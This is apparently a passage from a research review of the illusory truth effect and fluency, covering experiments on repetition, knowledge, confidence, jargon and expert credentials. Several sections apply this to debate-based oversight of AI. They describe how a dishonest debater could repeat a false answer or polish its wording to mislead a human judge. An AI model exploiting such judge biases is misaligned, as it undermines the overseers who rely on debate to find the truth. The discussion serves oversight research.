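To distinguish between the models, Shechter and Klauer needed falsehoods that almost everyone would recognize as false. Their first experiment used 120 sets of three similar statements, each containing a true statement and a plausible falsehood from earlier research and an implausible falsehood they wrote to match. The 198 participants rated how interesting 60 statements were and then judged 120 as true or false, never seeing two from the same set. If fluency comes first, repetition should raise belief in the implausible falsehoods at least as much as in the plausible ones, whereas if knowledge comes first, repetition should have little effect on the implausible ones.

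The repetition effect (Cohen's d) was 0.17 for implausible falsehoods, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for truths, a significant difference across the three types of statement (p = 0.022). Here d is the average change divided by the spread of that change between participants, so these figures are not directly comparable with the pooled g of 0.37 for the whole literature. The knowledge-first model fitted well, but the fluency-first model fitted badly, even when Shechter and Klauer let implausible statements differ from the others in both their initial fluency and their boost from repetition.

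This is good evidence against the fluency-first model, but weaker evidence that knowledge stops fluency from affecting judgment. The effect on implausible falsehoods was still statistically significant (p = 0.021), although this is compatible with the knowledge-first model if people sometimes fail to retrieve an obvious fact. The difference between the effects on implausible and plausible falsehoods is also small, and their confidence intervals overlap widely (0.02 to 0.31 and 0.10 to 0.39).

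A third possibility, which neither model covers, is the constant shift that Aktepe and Heck fitted to the plausibility experiments. It would also give a smaller effect for implausible falsehoods. People would still respond to fluency, but their knowledge would protect them by outweighing it. Shechter and Klauer did not compare their models with this one.

Shechter and Klauer also note that participants who saw obviously absurd statements may have guessed what the experiment was about. They wanted to rule out the possibility that implausible statements are simply awkward to read, too. Their second experiment therefore kept the statements the same and varied how easily people could recall or work out the answer.

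### Helpful clues

In the second experiment, 126 students at the University of Freiburg saw a sentence before each statement, and the sentence stayed on the screen beside the statement. Half of the sentences contained a helpful clue. For example, before judging whether a glider or a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, a participant might read that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. The other half were irrelevant, such as a remark about the inventor of an early steam engine before a statement on another topic. The researchers had chosen clues that improved judgments in a pretest.

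Helpful clues made participants better at telling true statements from false ones. The difference between how often they called true and false statements true had a d of 4.13 with helpful clues and 2.21 with irrelevant ones. But the helpful clues did not significantly change the effect of having seen a statement before.

The knowledge-first model does not easily explain this result. If the clues help people retrieve knowledge, people should fall back on fluency less often, and the repetition effect should shrink. Shechter and Klauer nevertheless count the experiment in the model's favor, because the model fitted the whole pattern of verdicts much better than the fluency-first model did. But its predictions also differed from the data by more than chance would explain (p = 0.001).

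Repetition had a clear effect on true statements (d = 0.50) and a smaller, non-significant effect on false ones (d = 0.14), whereas both models predict a larger effect on false statements. The fluency-first model was further off because it predicts a greater difference in that direction. The experiment therefore shows that the knowledge-first model is less inaccurate in this setting, but it does not show that people consult their knowledge first.

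Labels can also supply knowledge, by giving readers the verdict that a clue leaves them to work out. Ye and colleagues report that labeling information as disputed by a fact-checker had little impact on the repetition effect, while a more explicit label such as "false" eliminated it. A judge who accepts such a label relies on whoever attached it, so the label does not help them verify the claim.

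### Bias or poorer discrimination

Schmidt and Heck describe the disagreement between the models in another way. In the worked example, the knowledge-first judge says "true" to 91% of new truths and 11% of new falsehoods, a gap of 80 percentage points. Repetition raises both figures by one point, so the gap stays the same. The judge becomes more inclined to say "true" but no worse at telling truths from falsehoods, which psychologists call a shift in response bias.

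Repetition narrows the fluency-first judge's gap from 72 points (91% against 19%) to 64 (92% against 28%), which reduces the judge's discrimination, the ability to tell true from false. In general, the gap equals K in the knowledge-first model and (1-F)K in the fluency-first model, so anything that raises F reduces the fluency-first judge's discrimination.

Schmidt and Heck ran three online experiments in Germany with 170, 208 and 240 participants. They used 96 trivia statements. People in an earlier study had judged half of these with 89% accuracy and the other half with 52%, barely better than chance. Schmidt and Heck told some participants that 70% of the statements they would judge were true and told others that 30% were. In the third experiment, these figures were 75% and 25%. The stated share should change how people guess but not what they know, which gives the models another effect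 to explain. Participants could earn a bonus of up to 50% of their fee for correct verdicts in the second experiment, and up to 150% in the third.

Averaging the published percentages over the six groups, two in each experiment, gives these shares of "true" verdicts:

| Type of statement | New | Repeated | Rise in percentage points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known falsehoods | 21.0% | 30.6% | 9.5 | 0.50 |
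| Unknown falsehoods | 41.3% | 50.8% | 9.4 | 0.38 |
| Known truths | 76.6% | 81.0% | 4.4 | 0.26 |
| Unknown truths | 52.6% | 61.1% | 8.5 | 0.35 |

Repetition raised belief in known falsehoods as much as in unknown ones. This is the strongest evidence so far against the first premise, which implies a clearly smaller rise when people know the answer. The results for true statements fit the premise better, since belief in known truths rose about half as much as belief in unknown ones. The gap in belief between known truths and known falsehoods narrowed from about 56 points to 50, as it would if repetition made people worse at telling true statements from false ones.

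Repetition raised the log-odds of judging a statement true by 0.38 for known statements and 0.36 for unknown ones, averaged over truths and falsehoods. So on average, people were about as sensitive to repetition when they were likely to know the answer as when they were not. The plausibility experiments also gave little sign that uncertainty makes people more sensitive to repetition. But a constant shift in log-odds would not explain why known falsehoods gained nearly twice as much as known truths.

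Neither processing model matches these figures closely. With Schmidt and Heck's parameter estimates, the knowledge-first model with separate values of K for truths and falsehoods predicts an average rise of about 6 points for known falsehoods and 11 for unknown ones. The fluency-first model predicts rises of about 12 and 8. The observed rises, 9.5 and 9.4, fall between the two models' predictions.

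Some participants did not know the answers to the "known" statements, and the rise for known falsehoods could come from them alone. But repetition would have to affect them unusually strongly. According to the knowledge-first estimates, participants retrieved the answer for roughly half of the known falsehoods. To produce the whole rise, the other half of the judgments would have to rise by about 18 points, nearly twice the rise for unknown falsehoods.

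Schmidt and Heck's formal comparison of the models had mixed results. When they combined everyone's answers, the fluency-first model did best on their standard measures in all three experiments. The version of the knowledge-first model that assumes equal knowledge of truths and falsehoods was rejected in the second and third experiments. The version that lets the two differ was not rejected at the significance level they had set in advance. When they accounted for differences between individuals, this second version did best in the first two experiments and the fluency-first model did best in the third.

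The comparison between the two models was not quite even, because Schmidt and Heck could not give the fluency-first model separate values of K for truths and falsehoods. The data would not have been enough to determine them. They cautiously conclude that the evidence favors reduced discrimination, but say that response bias remains a possible explanation.

### What the fluency parameter measures

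The experiments also raised doubts about whether F measures fluency. If it did, telling people that most statements are true should change G but not F. In the third experiment, the fluency-first estimate of F for repeated statements was 0.08 when participants expected 25% of statements to be true and 0.26 when they expected 75%. The second experiment found a similar difference, and the knowledge-first model showed the same pattern. Schmidt and Heck suggest that F may also capture other effects of repetition, such as recognizing the statement or finding it more coherent.

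Among participants who expected mostly false statements, repetition raised the share who accepted known falsehoods from 19% to 25%. Among those who expected mostly true statements, it raised the share from 29% to 44%, even though they could more than double their pay by judging correctly. A judge's expectations may therefore affect how much weight they give to familiarity. A debate judge knows that one side is defending a wrong answer, so the group that expected mostly false statements may better predict how the judge will behave. But a debater may make many true statements in support of a false conclusion.

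The doubt about F also limits what we can conclude from the models about polished writing, because the part of the repetition effect that overcomes knowledge may come from recognition and have little to do with ease of reading.

### How repetition affects a judgment as it forms

Response times can help distinguish a tendency to say "true" from the outset and a change in how someone weighs the statement, because the two affect response times differently. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (Stump, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) used a diffusion model, which treats a decision as a noisy build-up of evidence that ends when it reaches a boundary for "true" or one for "false". The drift rate is the average speed and direction of the build-up. A response bias starts the build-up closer to one boundary, so less evidence is needed to give that answer. Nondecision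 time covers everything else, such as reading the statement and pressing the key.

In one experiment, 75 participants judged new statements and statements they had seen ten minutes or a week earlier. Repetition made evidence for "true" build up faster, moved the starting point of the decision closer to "true" and shortened the nondecision time. All three effects were weaker after a week than after ten minutes.

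In the second experiment, 81 participants read a question and then judged a one-word answer, so the researchers could time the reading separately. People read repeated questions faster. When the researchers modeled only the time spent on the answer, the head start for "true" remained but the faster build-up of evidence did not. The faster build-up reappeared when they included the reading time, so the researchers suggest that people may begin to weigh the evidence while still reading the question.

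These results fit poorly with the idea that people consult knowledge and fluency strictly one after the other. If repetition both gives "true" a head start and adds to the evidence for it, knowledge can pull the judgment towards "false" at the same time. In a simple version of the diffusion model, a head start that raises an uninformed person's share of "true" verdicts from 50% to 60% would raise the share from 5% to about 9% for someone whose knowledge points firmly to "false". These figures are only illustrative, since Stump and colleagues compared repeated with new statements, not informed with uninformed people.

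### What partial protection can mean

Knowledge protects people in that they accept fewer falsehoods. In Schmidt and Heck's experiments, participants accepted 31% of repeated falsehoods when the answer was widely known and 51% when it was not. But they had also accepted fewer of the falsehoods with widely known answers before repetition, so the lower figure does not show that knowledge reduced the effect of repetition.

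Whether knowledge also reduces the effect of repetition is less clear. In Schmidt and Heck's experiments, it did so for truths but not for known falsehoods. In Shechter and Klauer's first experiment, knowledge slightly reduced the effect for implausible falsehoods, but in their second, helpful clues made no significant difference. In experiments, repetition affects even people who know the answer, contrary to the old assumption that they are immune. They may still be immune when they actually bring the answer to mind.

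If the knowledge-first model is right, knowledge protects people completely whenever they retrieve it, so the way to help them is to prompt them to retrieve it. That may be why an instruction to focus on accuracy at the first encounter can prevent the effect of repetition, as Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) found in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*. Schmidt and Heck also cite an earlier experiment in which older adults relied more on their knowledge and resisted repeated falsehoods that contradicted it, so different models may describe different people.

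If the fluency-first model is right, people judge some claims without using what they know, however well they know the subject. But in Schmidt and Heck's experiments, the estimated probability that repetition settled the verdict on a repeated statement was only 5% to 26% across the six groups. "Fluency first" refers to the order of the steps in the model, not to how often fluency decides the verdict.

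The models predict the same verdicts when K is zero, so the dispute between them does not matter for a judge who starts a debate with no relevant knowledge. It matters when comparing that judge with an expert. If repetition increases belief in known falsehoods as much as in unknown ones, an expert judge would be right more often than a layperson but might respond to repetition just as strongly.

The dispute also matters for what a debate can achieve by informing its judge. The students in Freiburg, like a debate judge, received relevant information just before they had to decide. The information made them much more accurate but not measurably less responsive to repetition. However, every helpful clue in that experiment was accurate and went unchallenged, whereas a debate judge receives clues from both sides and has to work out which to trust.

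## Whether ease of reading is a fair guide to truth

The students in Freiburg responded to repetition even with relevant information in front of them. Relying on repetition is a fault only if familiarity misleads. In most repetition experiments, familiarity does not indicate whether a statement is true, because researchers repeat equal numbers of true and false statements. Elsewhere, people may have good reason to trust what they have met before. Whether they do depends on cue validity, or how well a cue such as ease of reading separates true from false claims in a given environment. Familiarity could have high validity among encyclopedia entries and none among advertisements.

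### Why a familiar claim may be more likely to be true

Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, defend fluency as a reasonable guide to truth. Only one figure for the height of the Pyramid of Cheops is true and any number are false, so people will meet the true figure most often unless a false one catches on. Speakers also mostly say what they believe. Finally, true statements are consistent with one another, and people find coherent material easier to process, sometimes without noticing that it is coherent.

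Reber and Unkelbach admit that researchers have hardly measured the correlation between fluency and truth in everyday life. To suggest that most of what people read is true, they cite a study of Wikipedia and a cancer database for patients, which found inaccuracy rates below 2% in both. But these are favorable examples, since their contributors are trying to be accurate.

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a familiar claim is true:

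P(true | familiar) = P(familiar | true) × P(true) / [P(familiar | true) × P(true) + P(familiar | false) × P(false)]

Suppose 80 of 100 claims are true, and someone has already seen 60% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. They will find 48 true claims and 6 false ones familiar, so a familiar claim has a 48 in 54 (89%) chance of being true. The table compares this case with one where only 20 of the 100 claims are true, and with another where only 20 are true and false claims also circulate more widely than true ones.

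| Environment | Familiar claims that are true | Unfamiliar claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 80% true, truths circulate more | 89% | 70% |
| 20% true, truths circulate more | 33% | 13% |
| 20% true, falsehoods circulate more | 11% | 30% |

In the middle row, a familiar claim is probably false but still more likely to be true than an unfamiliar one, so someone who had to choose between them should choose the familiar one. A low share of true claims does not make familiarity a sign of falsehood. That happens only when people are more likely to encounter a given false claim than a given true one, as in the bottom row.

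In the top two rows, the odds that a claim is true are 3.5 times as high if it is familiar. Repetition multiplies the odds of a "true" verdict by only 1.79 in the Truth Effect Database, so people who responded that strongly would be giving familiarity too little weight in those environments. In the bottom row, they would be adjusting their judgments in the wrong direction.

Reber and Unkelbach's own, simpler calculation assumes that exposure makes true and false statements equally fluent, so the probability that a fluent statement is true is the share of true statements among those a person has met. They count fluency as a justified guide if it leads to correct judgments more than half the time. If 90% of familiar statements are true and a person calls 60% of them true, roughly as students did in an earlier experiment, the person is right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. But someone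 who ignored fluency and called a random 60% of the statements true would do equally well, and someone who called them all true would be right 90% of the time. On these assumptions, people are right more than half the time only because most of the statements are true, and fluency does not help them tell true statements from false ones.

A reviewer's example, which Reber and Unkelbach print in a footnote, gives the opposite result. If one in 1,000 possible statements is true, and a person has met a third of the true ones but only one in 1,000 of the false ones, a familiar statement has about a 25% chance of being true. Familiarity has raised its probability 250-fold but is still not a guide that is right more than half the time. Reber and Unkelbach reply that they are concerned only with statements a person has met. The case for cue validity therefore depends less on their formula than on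 their reasons for thinking that truths circulate more than falsehoods.

Those reasons mostly concern repetition. They don't justify trusting a claim because it appears in dark print, but Reber and Unkelbach report that people seem unable to tell where a feeling of ease comes from.

### Teaching people that ease means falsehood

If people rely on fluency because it has usually served them well, then experience of it misleading them should change their habits. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, tested this with statements in colors that made them easy or hard to read. In the training phase, participants read statements they could tell were true or false, such as that a day has 24 hours or that aluminum is heavier than gold. For one group, all the easy-to-read statements were true and all the hard-to-read ones were false, and for another group this was reversed.

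Both groups then judged statements whose truth they did not know, such as a claim about how cactuses reproduce. The group that had seen easy truths judged easy statements truer, as people usually do, while the group that had seen easy falsehoods judged hard statements truer. The reversal appeared even when the test statements differed in repetition rather than color, which suggested that participants had learned something about ease in general. Two later experiments cast doubt on that conclusion. The usual response was harder to reverse when the training used repetition, and a reversal learned from color contrast did not carry over to repeated statements.

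Labels can have a similar effect. Ye and colleagues found that marking statements as false even reversed the truth effect on average. Marking them as true did not reliably change it, perhaps because people already assume that most of what they read is true. The question people are answering also matters. *“Questioning” the truth effect* (Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini, 2025) cites *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* for the finding that, in the context of fake news, people judged repeated information to be more fake than new information.

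These results count against the idea that people always take ease of reading as a sign of truth. But Unkelbach's participants learned from statements they could check, and ease perfectly predicted falsehood in their training. Someone judging claims in a superhuman domain has no such statements to learn from.

### A mostly false environment

Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024), in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, argue that it is rational to believe repeated statements more when their source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes mistakes. An example simpler than their model shows why. Suppose a question has five possible answers, initially equally likely, and a source gives the right one 80% of the time and each wrong one 5% of the time. An answer heard once has an 80% chance of being right. If the source answers again independently and gives the same answer, the chance rises to about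 98%, because two independent mistakes would rarely produce the same answer. If the source is right only 10% of the time and gives each wrong answer 22.5% of the time, hearing an answer twice lowers its chance of being right from 10% to about 5%.

To test whether people make this adjustment, the researchers showed participants 16 news headlines over three rounds and asked whether they would share, like or comment on them. Of these headlines, 12 were true in the high-quality condition and 4 in the low-quality condition. Participants then rated their belief in 18 headlines on a 100-point scale. Six of these came from the earlier rounds, three true and three false in both conditions.

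In the preregistered experiment, which had 4,947 participants, repetition raised belief substantially less in the low-quality condition. According to the abstract of *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, a majority of participants in that condition showed no truth effect, and some appeared to lower their belief in headlines they had seen before. The number of people who showed no effect is weak evidence on its own, because with only six repeated headlines each, many would show none by chance if the average effect were small. The difference between the two randomly assigned conditions is much better evidence that people adjust.

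The effects were small in absolute terms. Orchinik and colleagues report repetition effects of 0.8 to 3.8 points on the 100-point scale, and differences between the conditions of 0.75 to 2.3 points. In a further study, 2,484 participants rated statements by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Trust in the speaker predicted the size of the repetition effect better than the other characteristics the researchers examined, such as how surprising a statement was.

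The adjustment was not necessarily an improvement, however. In both conditions, half of the repeated headlines were true, but 75% of the new headlines in the final test were true in the high-quality condition and 25% in the low-quality one. A repeated headline was therefore twice as likely to be true as a new one in the low-quality condition, where participants gave repetition less weight. They seem to have responded to the general quality of what they had read, which is sensible when nothing else is known, rather than to how well repetition separated true from false headlines in the test.

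### Advertisements and made-up brands

People do not always adjust even this far. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) had 527 people read 60 statements about products. For half of the participants, a red label marked 60% of the statements as advertising and a blue label marked 20% as the results of scientific studies. For the other half, these percentages were reversed. The remaining 20% had no label in either group. After about a minute of arithmetic, participants rated the truth of these statements and 60 new ones, all without labels.

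Participants rated the repeated statements as truer, and the effect was about the same whether they had read mostly advertising or mostly science (p = 0.575 for the difference). The label on a particular statement also made no significant difference to its later rating. Participants had probably noticed which source was more common, since people in an earlier experiment who had seen mostly advertising were much more likely to guess that a statement they remembered came from an advertisement. Participants apparently did not use that knowledge when judging truth.

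Advertising is biased but often accurate, so the difference in quality was smaller than in the headline experiment. The results may also differ because readers of real headlines can recognize some of the false ones and so get a sense of how far to trust the rest. Bell and colleagues invented all the brands, so participants could not find out whether the advertisements were less accurate than the studies. If this explains the different results, people need to be able to check some claims before they change how they treat those they cannot check. No experiment has yet compared the two situations directly.

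Warning people in advance that some statements are false may help. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) studied this warning, which researchers commonly give to participants, and Brashier and colleagues report that it halves the truth effect. A debate judge already knows that one side is wrong, but this does not help the judge decide which side to distrust.

### Judging the truth at first sight

To test the effect of focusing on accuracy, Brashier and colleagues had some participants rate how true statements were when they first saw them, while others rated how interesting the statements were. In two of the four experiments, with 68 and 89 students, a multiple-choice test at the end identified which answers each person knew. Participants chose "don't know" for about half of the questions, so probably few of their correct answers were guesses.

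The table gives the change that repetition made to the average rating of false statements, on a six-point scale.

| Knowledge and first task | Same session | Two days later |
|---|---|---|
| Known, rated for interest | +0.29 | +0.20 |
| Known, rated for truth | -0.12 | -0.09 |
| Unknown, rated for interest | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Unknown, rated for truth | +0.15 | +0.17 |

An accuracy focus removed the effect of repetition on falsehoods that participants knew to be false, and the protection lasted for two days. The small negative figures are not statistically significant. For falsehoods that participants did not recognize, the accuracy focus made practically no difference, as one would expect if asking about accuracy works by prompting people to retrieve what they know. On this evidence, a debate judge who asks "is this true?" at every line gets practically no protection against falsehoods the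 judge does not already recognize.

Bell and colleagues obtained a different result. In their second experiment, 519 people rated the truth of the product statements when they first saw them, and repetition then had no significant effect on later ratings (p = 0.175), whatever the proportion of advertising. The brands were invented, so retrieving knowledge about them cannot explain why repetition had no significant effect. Bell and colleagues suggest that participants sometimes remembered their earlier verdict and relied on it instead of on fluency. In support of this, the advertising label now had a small but significant effect on later ratings.

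The two findings are hard to reconcile. One difference is that Brashier and colleagues told participants not to worry about matching their earlier ratings. Product claims and trivia may also behave differently, or participants may have reasoned from their general knowledge of products. If remembered verdicts explain the result, the protection has limited value for an uninformed judge. The judge's belief stops rising with each repetition but stays where the first impression left it, and ease of reading may already have influenced that impression.

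Turning statements into questions may protect people from the effect of repetition even when they lack relevant knowledge. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini used largely unknown trivia, showing some participants statements such as "The largest lithium deposits in the world are located in Bolivia" and others the corresponding questions. In their first experiment, with 100 participants, repetition had a large effect on statements (d = 0.87) and a small, non-significant one on questions (d = 0.24). Two larger experiments confirmed that questions reduced the effect but did not remove it. Mattavelli and colleagues suggest that people expect a repeated assertion to be true but have no such expectation of a repeated question. A debate judge would seldom have this protection, since nearly everything the judge reads is an assertion.

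### Repetition and confidence

Repetition makes it harder for judges to recognize which of their verdicts are shaky, and so when to ask for more evidence or decline to rule. Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024), in *The illusory certainty*, analyzed three experiments in which 247 people gave 29,490 verdicts on difficult trivia and rated their confidence in each from 1 ("very uncertain") to 6 ("very certain"). Average confidence was higher for repeated statements than for new ones, by 0.62 to 0.75 points ten minutes after the first encounter and by 0.15 to 0.30 points after a week. Whether a statement was true had no systematic influence on these effects.

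Repetition also made people more confident when they rejected a statement. Ten minutes after the first encounter, it raised confidence in "false" verdicts by 0.23 to 0.41 points and in "true" verdicts by 0.67 to 0.89. A general sense of familiarity would explain both increases. This is a problem for overseeing AI systems because a judge's confidence may partly reflect how often a point came up. A rule that accepts only confident verdicts could then select the debates with the most repetition. Phrasing points as questions might again reduce the problem, since Mattavelli and colleagues found that repetition increased certainty less for questions than for statements.

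### When the writer chooses the wording in order to win

Most of the reasons for trusting fluency do not hold in a debate. The judge cannot assume that most answers are true, because at most one of two opposing answers is right. False claims are not spread across many different answers, because the dishonest side defends the same wrong answer throughout and can repeat it as often as the honest side repeats the right one. The judge also cannot assume that speakers say what they believe. Reber and Unkelbach themselves make an exception for marketing and political campaigns, where people repeat claims to persuade.

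Repetition within a debate is also poor evidence in itself. In the five-answer example, hearing an answer twice was informative because the source answered afresh each time. A debater who restates a point is more like a witness who reads the same statement aloud twice. A judge might try to correct for this by considering how trustworthy the debater is, but the title finding of *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) is that repetition also raises trust in the source.

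Coherence is the remaining possible link between ease and truth. A true account may be easier to follow because its parts fit together, while a false one may need awkward additions to survive an opponent's questions. If so, the easier account will be true more than half the time. But a skilled writer can make a false account read smoothly by leaving out what does not fit. If both sides can write equally well whatever they are defending, ease will carry no information about which side is right.

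Fluency can sway judges without making them much less accurate on average, provided it is unrelated to which side is honest. Suppose that the arguments alone would lead 70% of judges to the right answer, and that the smoother side gains 0.58 in log-odds, the average effect of repetition in the Truth Effect Database. Then 81% of judges get the answer right if the honest side is smoother, and 57% do if the dishonest side is. If each is smoother in half of the debates, the average is 69%, close to the 70% expected without fluency. Accuracy would fall much further if the dishonest side were regularly the smoother one.

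That could happen because a debater with weak evidence has more to gain from polish, or because training debaters to win rewards whatever wording persuades the judge. How well ease of reading indicates truth then depends partly on how judges use it. If judges trust clear writing, a dishonest debater has a reason to write clearly. If they learn to distrust it, as Unkelbach's participants did, a dishonest debater can write more awkwardly, and an honest one who writes clearly is believed less.

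The people running the debates could measure how often the side that reads more smoothly is right on questions whose answers they know, and correct their judges accordingly. They would have to assume the same relationship holds on questions beyond human expertise, although debaters may find it easier to make a false answer read well when nobody can check the details.

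## Style, jargon and length as substitutes for checking

A debate judge reads arguments several paragraphs long, which can impress for reasons other than ease of reading. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) staged a mock trial in which a biochemist testified about PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. In one version, he said that PCBs caused liver disease and cancer in laboratory animals. In another, he reported "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". The plain version is easier to follow, but a listener may suspect that a witness who uses technical terms knows more.

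Besides fluency, at least three cues can influence readers who cannot verify a text's claims. The first is signs of expertise, such as credentials, technical terms or equations, which suggest that the writer knows the subject. The second is length, whether or not the extra words add evidence. The third is felt understanding, the reader's impression of having grasped the matter, which people can have without being able to explain it. These cues often conflict. For example, jargon makes a text less fluent but adds a sign of expertise, so when jargon persuades people, fluency is unlikely to be the reason.

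Two theories of persuasion from the 1980s, one by Chaiken and one by Petty and Cacioppo, predict when surface cues matter. In both, people who are willing and able to examine an argument respond mainly to its quality, while others fall back on cues such as the speaker's reputation. In an experiment by Ratneshwar and Chaiken, cited by Cooper and colleagues, readers relied on the source's apparent expertise when a message was complex, but not when it was easy to understand. If the theories are right, people should rely more on surface cues when they are less able to check a claim. Testing this requires varying both the cue and people's ability to assess the argument.

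### Credentials and complicated testimony

Cooper and colleagues showed 54 adults an hour-long video of a worker's lawsuit in which the only question was whether PCBs had caused his cancer. For some jurors, the worker's expert had degrees from prestigious universities, 45 published articles and a post as a journal editor. For others, he had degrees from obscure institutions and far fewer publications. He testified either in jargon or in plain language, and four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the two versions conveyed the same information. The opposing expert always had impressive credentials and spoke in jargon.

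The table shows how many jurors sided with the worker, using counts that follow from the published group sizes and totals.

| The worker's expert | Testimony in jargon | Plain testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Strong credentials | 11 of 12 (92%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| Modest credentials | 10 of 16 (63%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |

Strong credentials helped the expert when the testimony was hard to follow and, if anything, hurt when it was plain. The jurors' estimates of the probability that PCBs had caused the illness followed the same pattern. After testimony in jargon, they averaged 96% for the expert with strong credentials and 49% for the expert with weaker ones. After plain testimony, the averages were 53% for the expert with strong credentials and 70% for the other.

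The statistical evidence is weaker than reported. Cooper and colleagues report p = 0.001 for the difference between 92% and 63%, but the test they used gives about 0.18 with groups of 12 and 16. They report p < 0.01 for the change in the effect of credentials between the two styles, but recalculating from the counts gives about 0.04. The probability estimates support the change more strongly (p < 0.001). However, the researchers assigned jurors to versions in 19 small groups, not individually, so the results are less certain than they would be with 54 independent jurors.

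It is also unclear whether jurors relied on credentials because they could not assess the testimony. Jargon made the testimony harder to follow, but it may also have impressed jurors, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. When the expert had strong credentials, he was more persuasive in jargon than in plain language, the opposite of what fluency would produce. Cooper and colleagues speculate that jurors expected an eminent scientist to sound like one and reacted badly when he did not. Jurors answered about seven of ten questions about the trial correctly, with no clear difference between conditions, so those who heard the jargon had at least retained the facts. Jurors could not verify whether PCBs had caused the cancer in either condition.

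Later research on mock juries gives the idea some support. According to a press release from the US National Science Foundation, Cooper also found that an expert's pay influenced jurors, and that pay and credentials mattered more when testimony was complex. In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) examined whether jurors could judge the research itself. Participants heard two opposing experts, one with much better research. Individual jurors were less accurate when cross-examination covered only credentials than when it also exposed the flaws in the weaker research.

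That result is encouraging for debate, in which each side has a reason to expose the other's flaws. But as the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* notes, cross-examination and opposing experts help jurors see flaws only some of the time. Salerno and colleagues also found that a group of jurors was more likely to reach the accurate verdict when those who favored the stronger research talked more about surface cues such as the experts' credentials.

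### Easy texts and trust in one's own judgment

Jargon made claims less persuasive in a series of experiments on popular science. In *The seduction of easiness* (Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues, 2012), laypeople read short arguments for medical claims, written either with many technical terms or with familiar words in their place. Readers of the easy version agreed more with the claim, were more confident in their own judgment and felt less need to consult an expert, according to a later paper in the series, *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021).

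Easy text seems to be more believable because it makes readers feel they understand the subject. Readers who can follow a text may conclude that they can also judge whether it is right, even though the explanation leaves out most of what an expert would need to know. A 2017 experiment found the same pattern with real articles. Those that journalists had written for the public were easier than those intended for experts. Fradera, writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that the experiment had 73 participants with an average age of 34.

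The 2021 experiment tested whether ease still matters when people already have an opinion. All 43 participants were students who firmly believed that humans are the main cause of climate change. Each read four texts, two attributing climate change to human activities and two to natural causes such as changes in the sun. One text of each kind was easy and the other difficult. The table gives the averages over both kinds of text, on scales from 1 to 7.

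| Measure | Easy texts | Difficult texts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim | 4.40 | 3.87 |
| Credibility of the author | 4.33 | 3.49 |
| Trust in own judgment | 3.95 | 3.28 |
| Wish to rely on an expert | 4.28 | 4.63 |

Easy text raised agreement, credibility and the students' trust in their own judgment only when the claim fitted what they already believed. When the text contradicted their beliefs, an easy version was no more persuasive than a difficult one. For agreement, the evidence that the effect of ease depended on prior belief was only marginal (p = 0.066).

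Earlier experiments in the series found that a text's ease influenced readers less once they knew that the claim was controversial or the topic complex. A debate judge receives both warnings, since an opponent disputes the claim throughout. But the warnings only reduced the effect, and easy texts still had an advantage when their source was obviously not credible.

None of these comparisons shows that laypeople rely on ease more than experts do, because all the participants were laypeople. They do reveal a different danger for an uninformed judge, which is that an easy text may make readers feel less ignorant when they still don't know the subject. A difficult text reminds them that they don't. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* found evidence that people give experts more weight when they feel ignorant. By weakening that feeling, smooth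 prose, like repetition, could make a judge less likely to ask for more detail or decline to rule.

*Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries* (Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest experiment to vary ease and signs of expertise separately. In it, 1,467 lay readers read four short summaries of research, which varied in how easy they were and how scientific their style was. A more scientific style made both the text and its author seem more trustworthy. Ease had no effect on how trustworthy either seemed, and it did not change the effect of style.

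This conflicts with the experiment in which the 43 students rated authors as more credible when their texts were easy. The conflict may be partly because the two experiments changed different things. Replacing technical terms makes a text easier but also less scientific, so any gain in credibility from ease would have to outweigh the loss of a sign of expertise. Jonas and colleagues varied the two independently, which should have made an effect of ease easier to see. Their result casts doubt on whether easy wording reliably increases trust, but it does not overturn the earlier findings on agreement and confidence, which are different from trustworthiness.

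### Irrelevant neuroscience

The clearest comparisons between experts and novices come from research on explanations that include irrelevant neuroscience. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an item on the "curse of knowledge" from the original study by Weisberg and colleagues (2008). The curse is the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation is that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view, while a bad one only restates the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Either could come with the statement that brain scans link the curse to circuits in the frontal lobe. This adds nothing to the explanation because it leaves out how those circuits produce the mistake.

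Weisberg and colleagues asked 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts how satisfying they found good and bad explanations, with and without irrelevant neuroscience. All three groups preferred the good explanations. Adding the neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and the students, but not to the experts. It made good explanations less satisfying to the experts. The students' course evidently had not taught them enough to discount the irrelevant neuroscience.

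Other researchers have repeated the basic effect. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 385 students in total. In one, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of both good and circular explanations. Adding brain scan images had no further effect. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and failed to confirm an earlier claim that such images make articles more credible.

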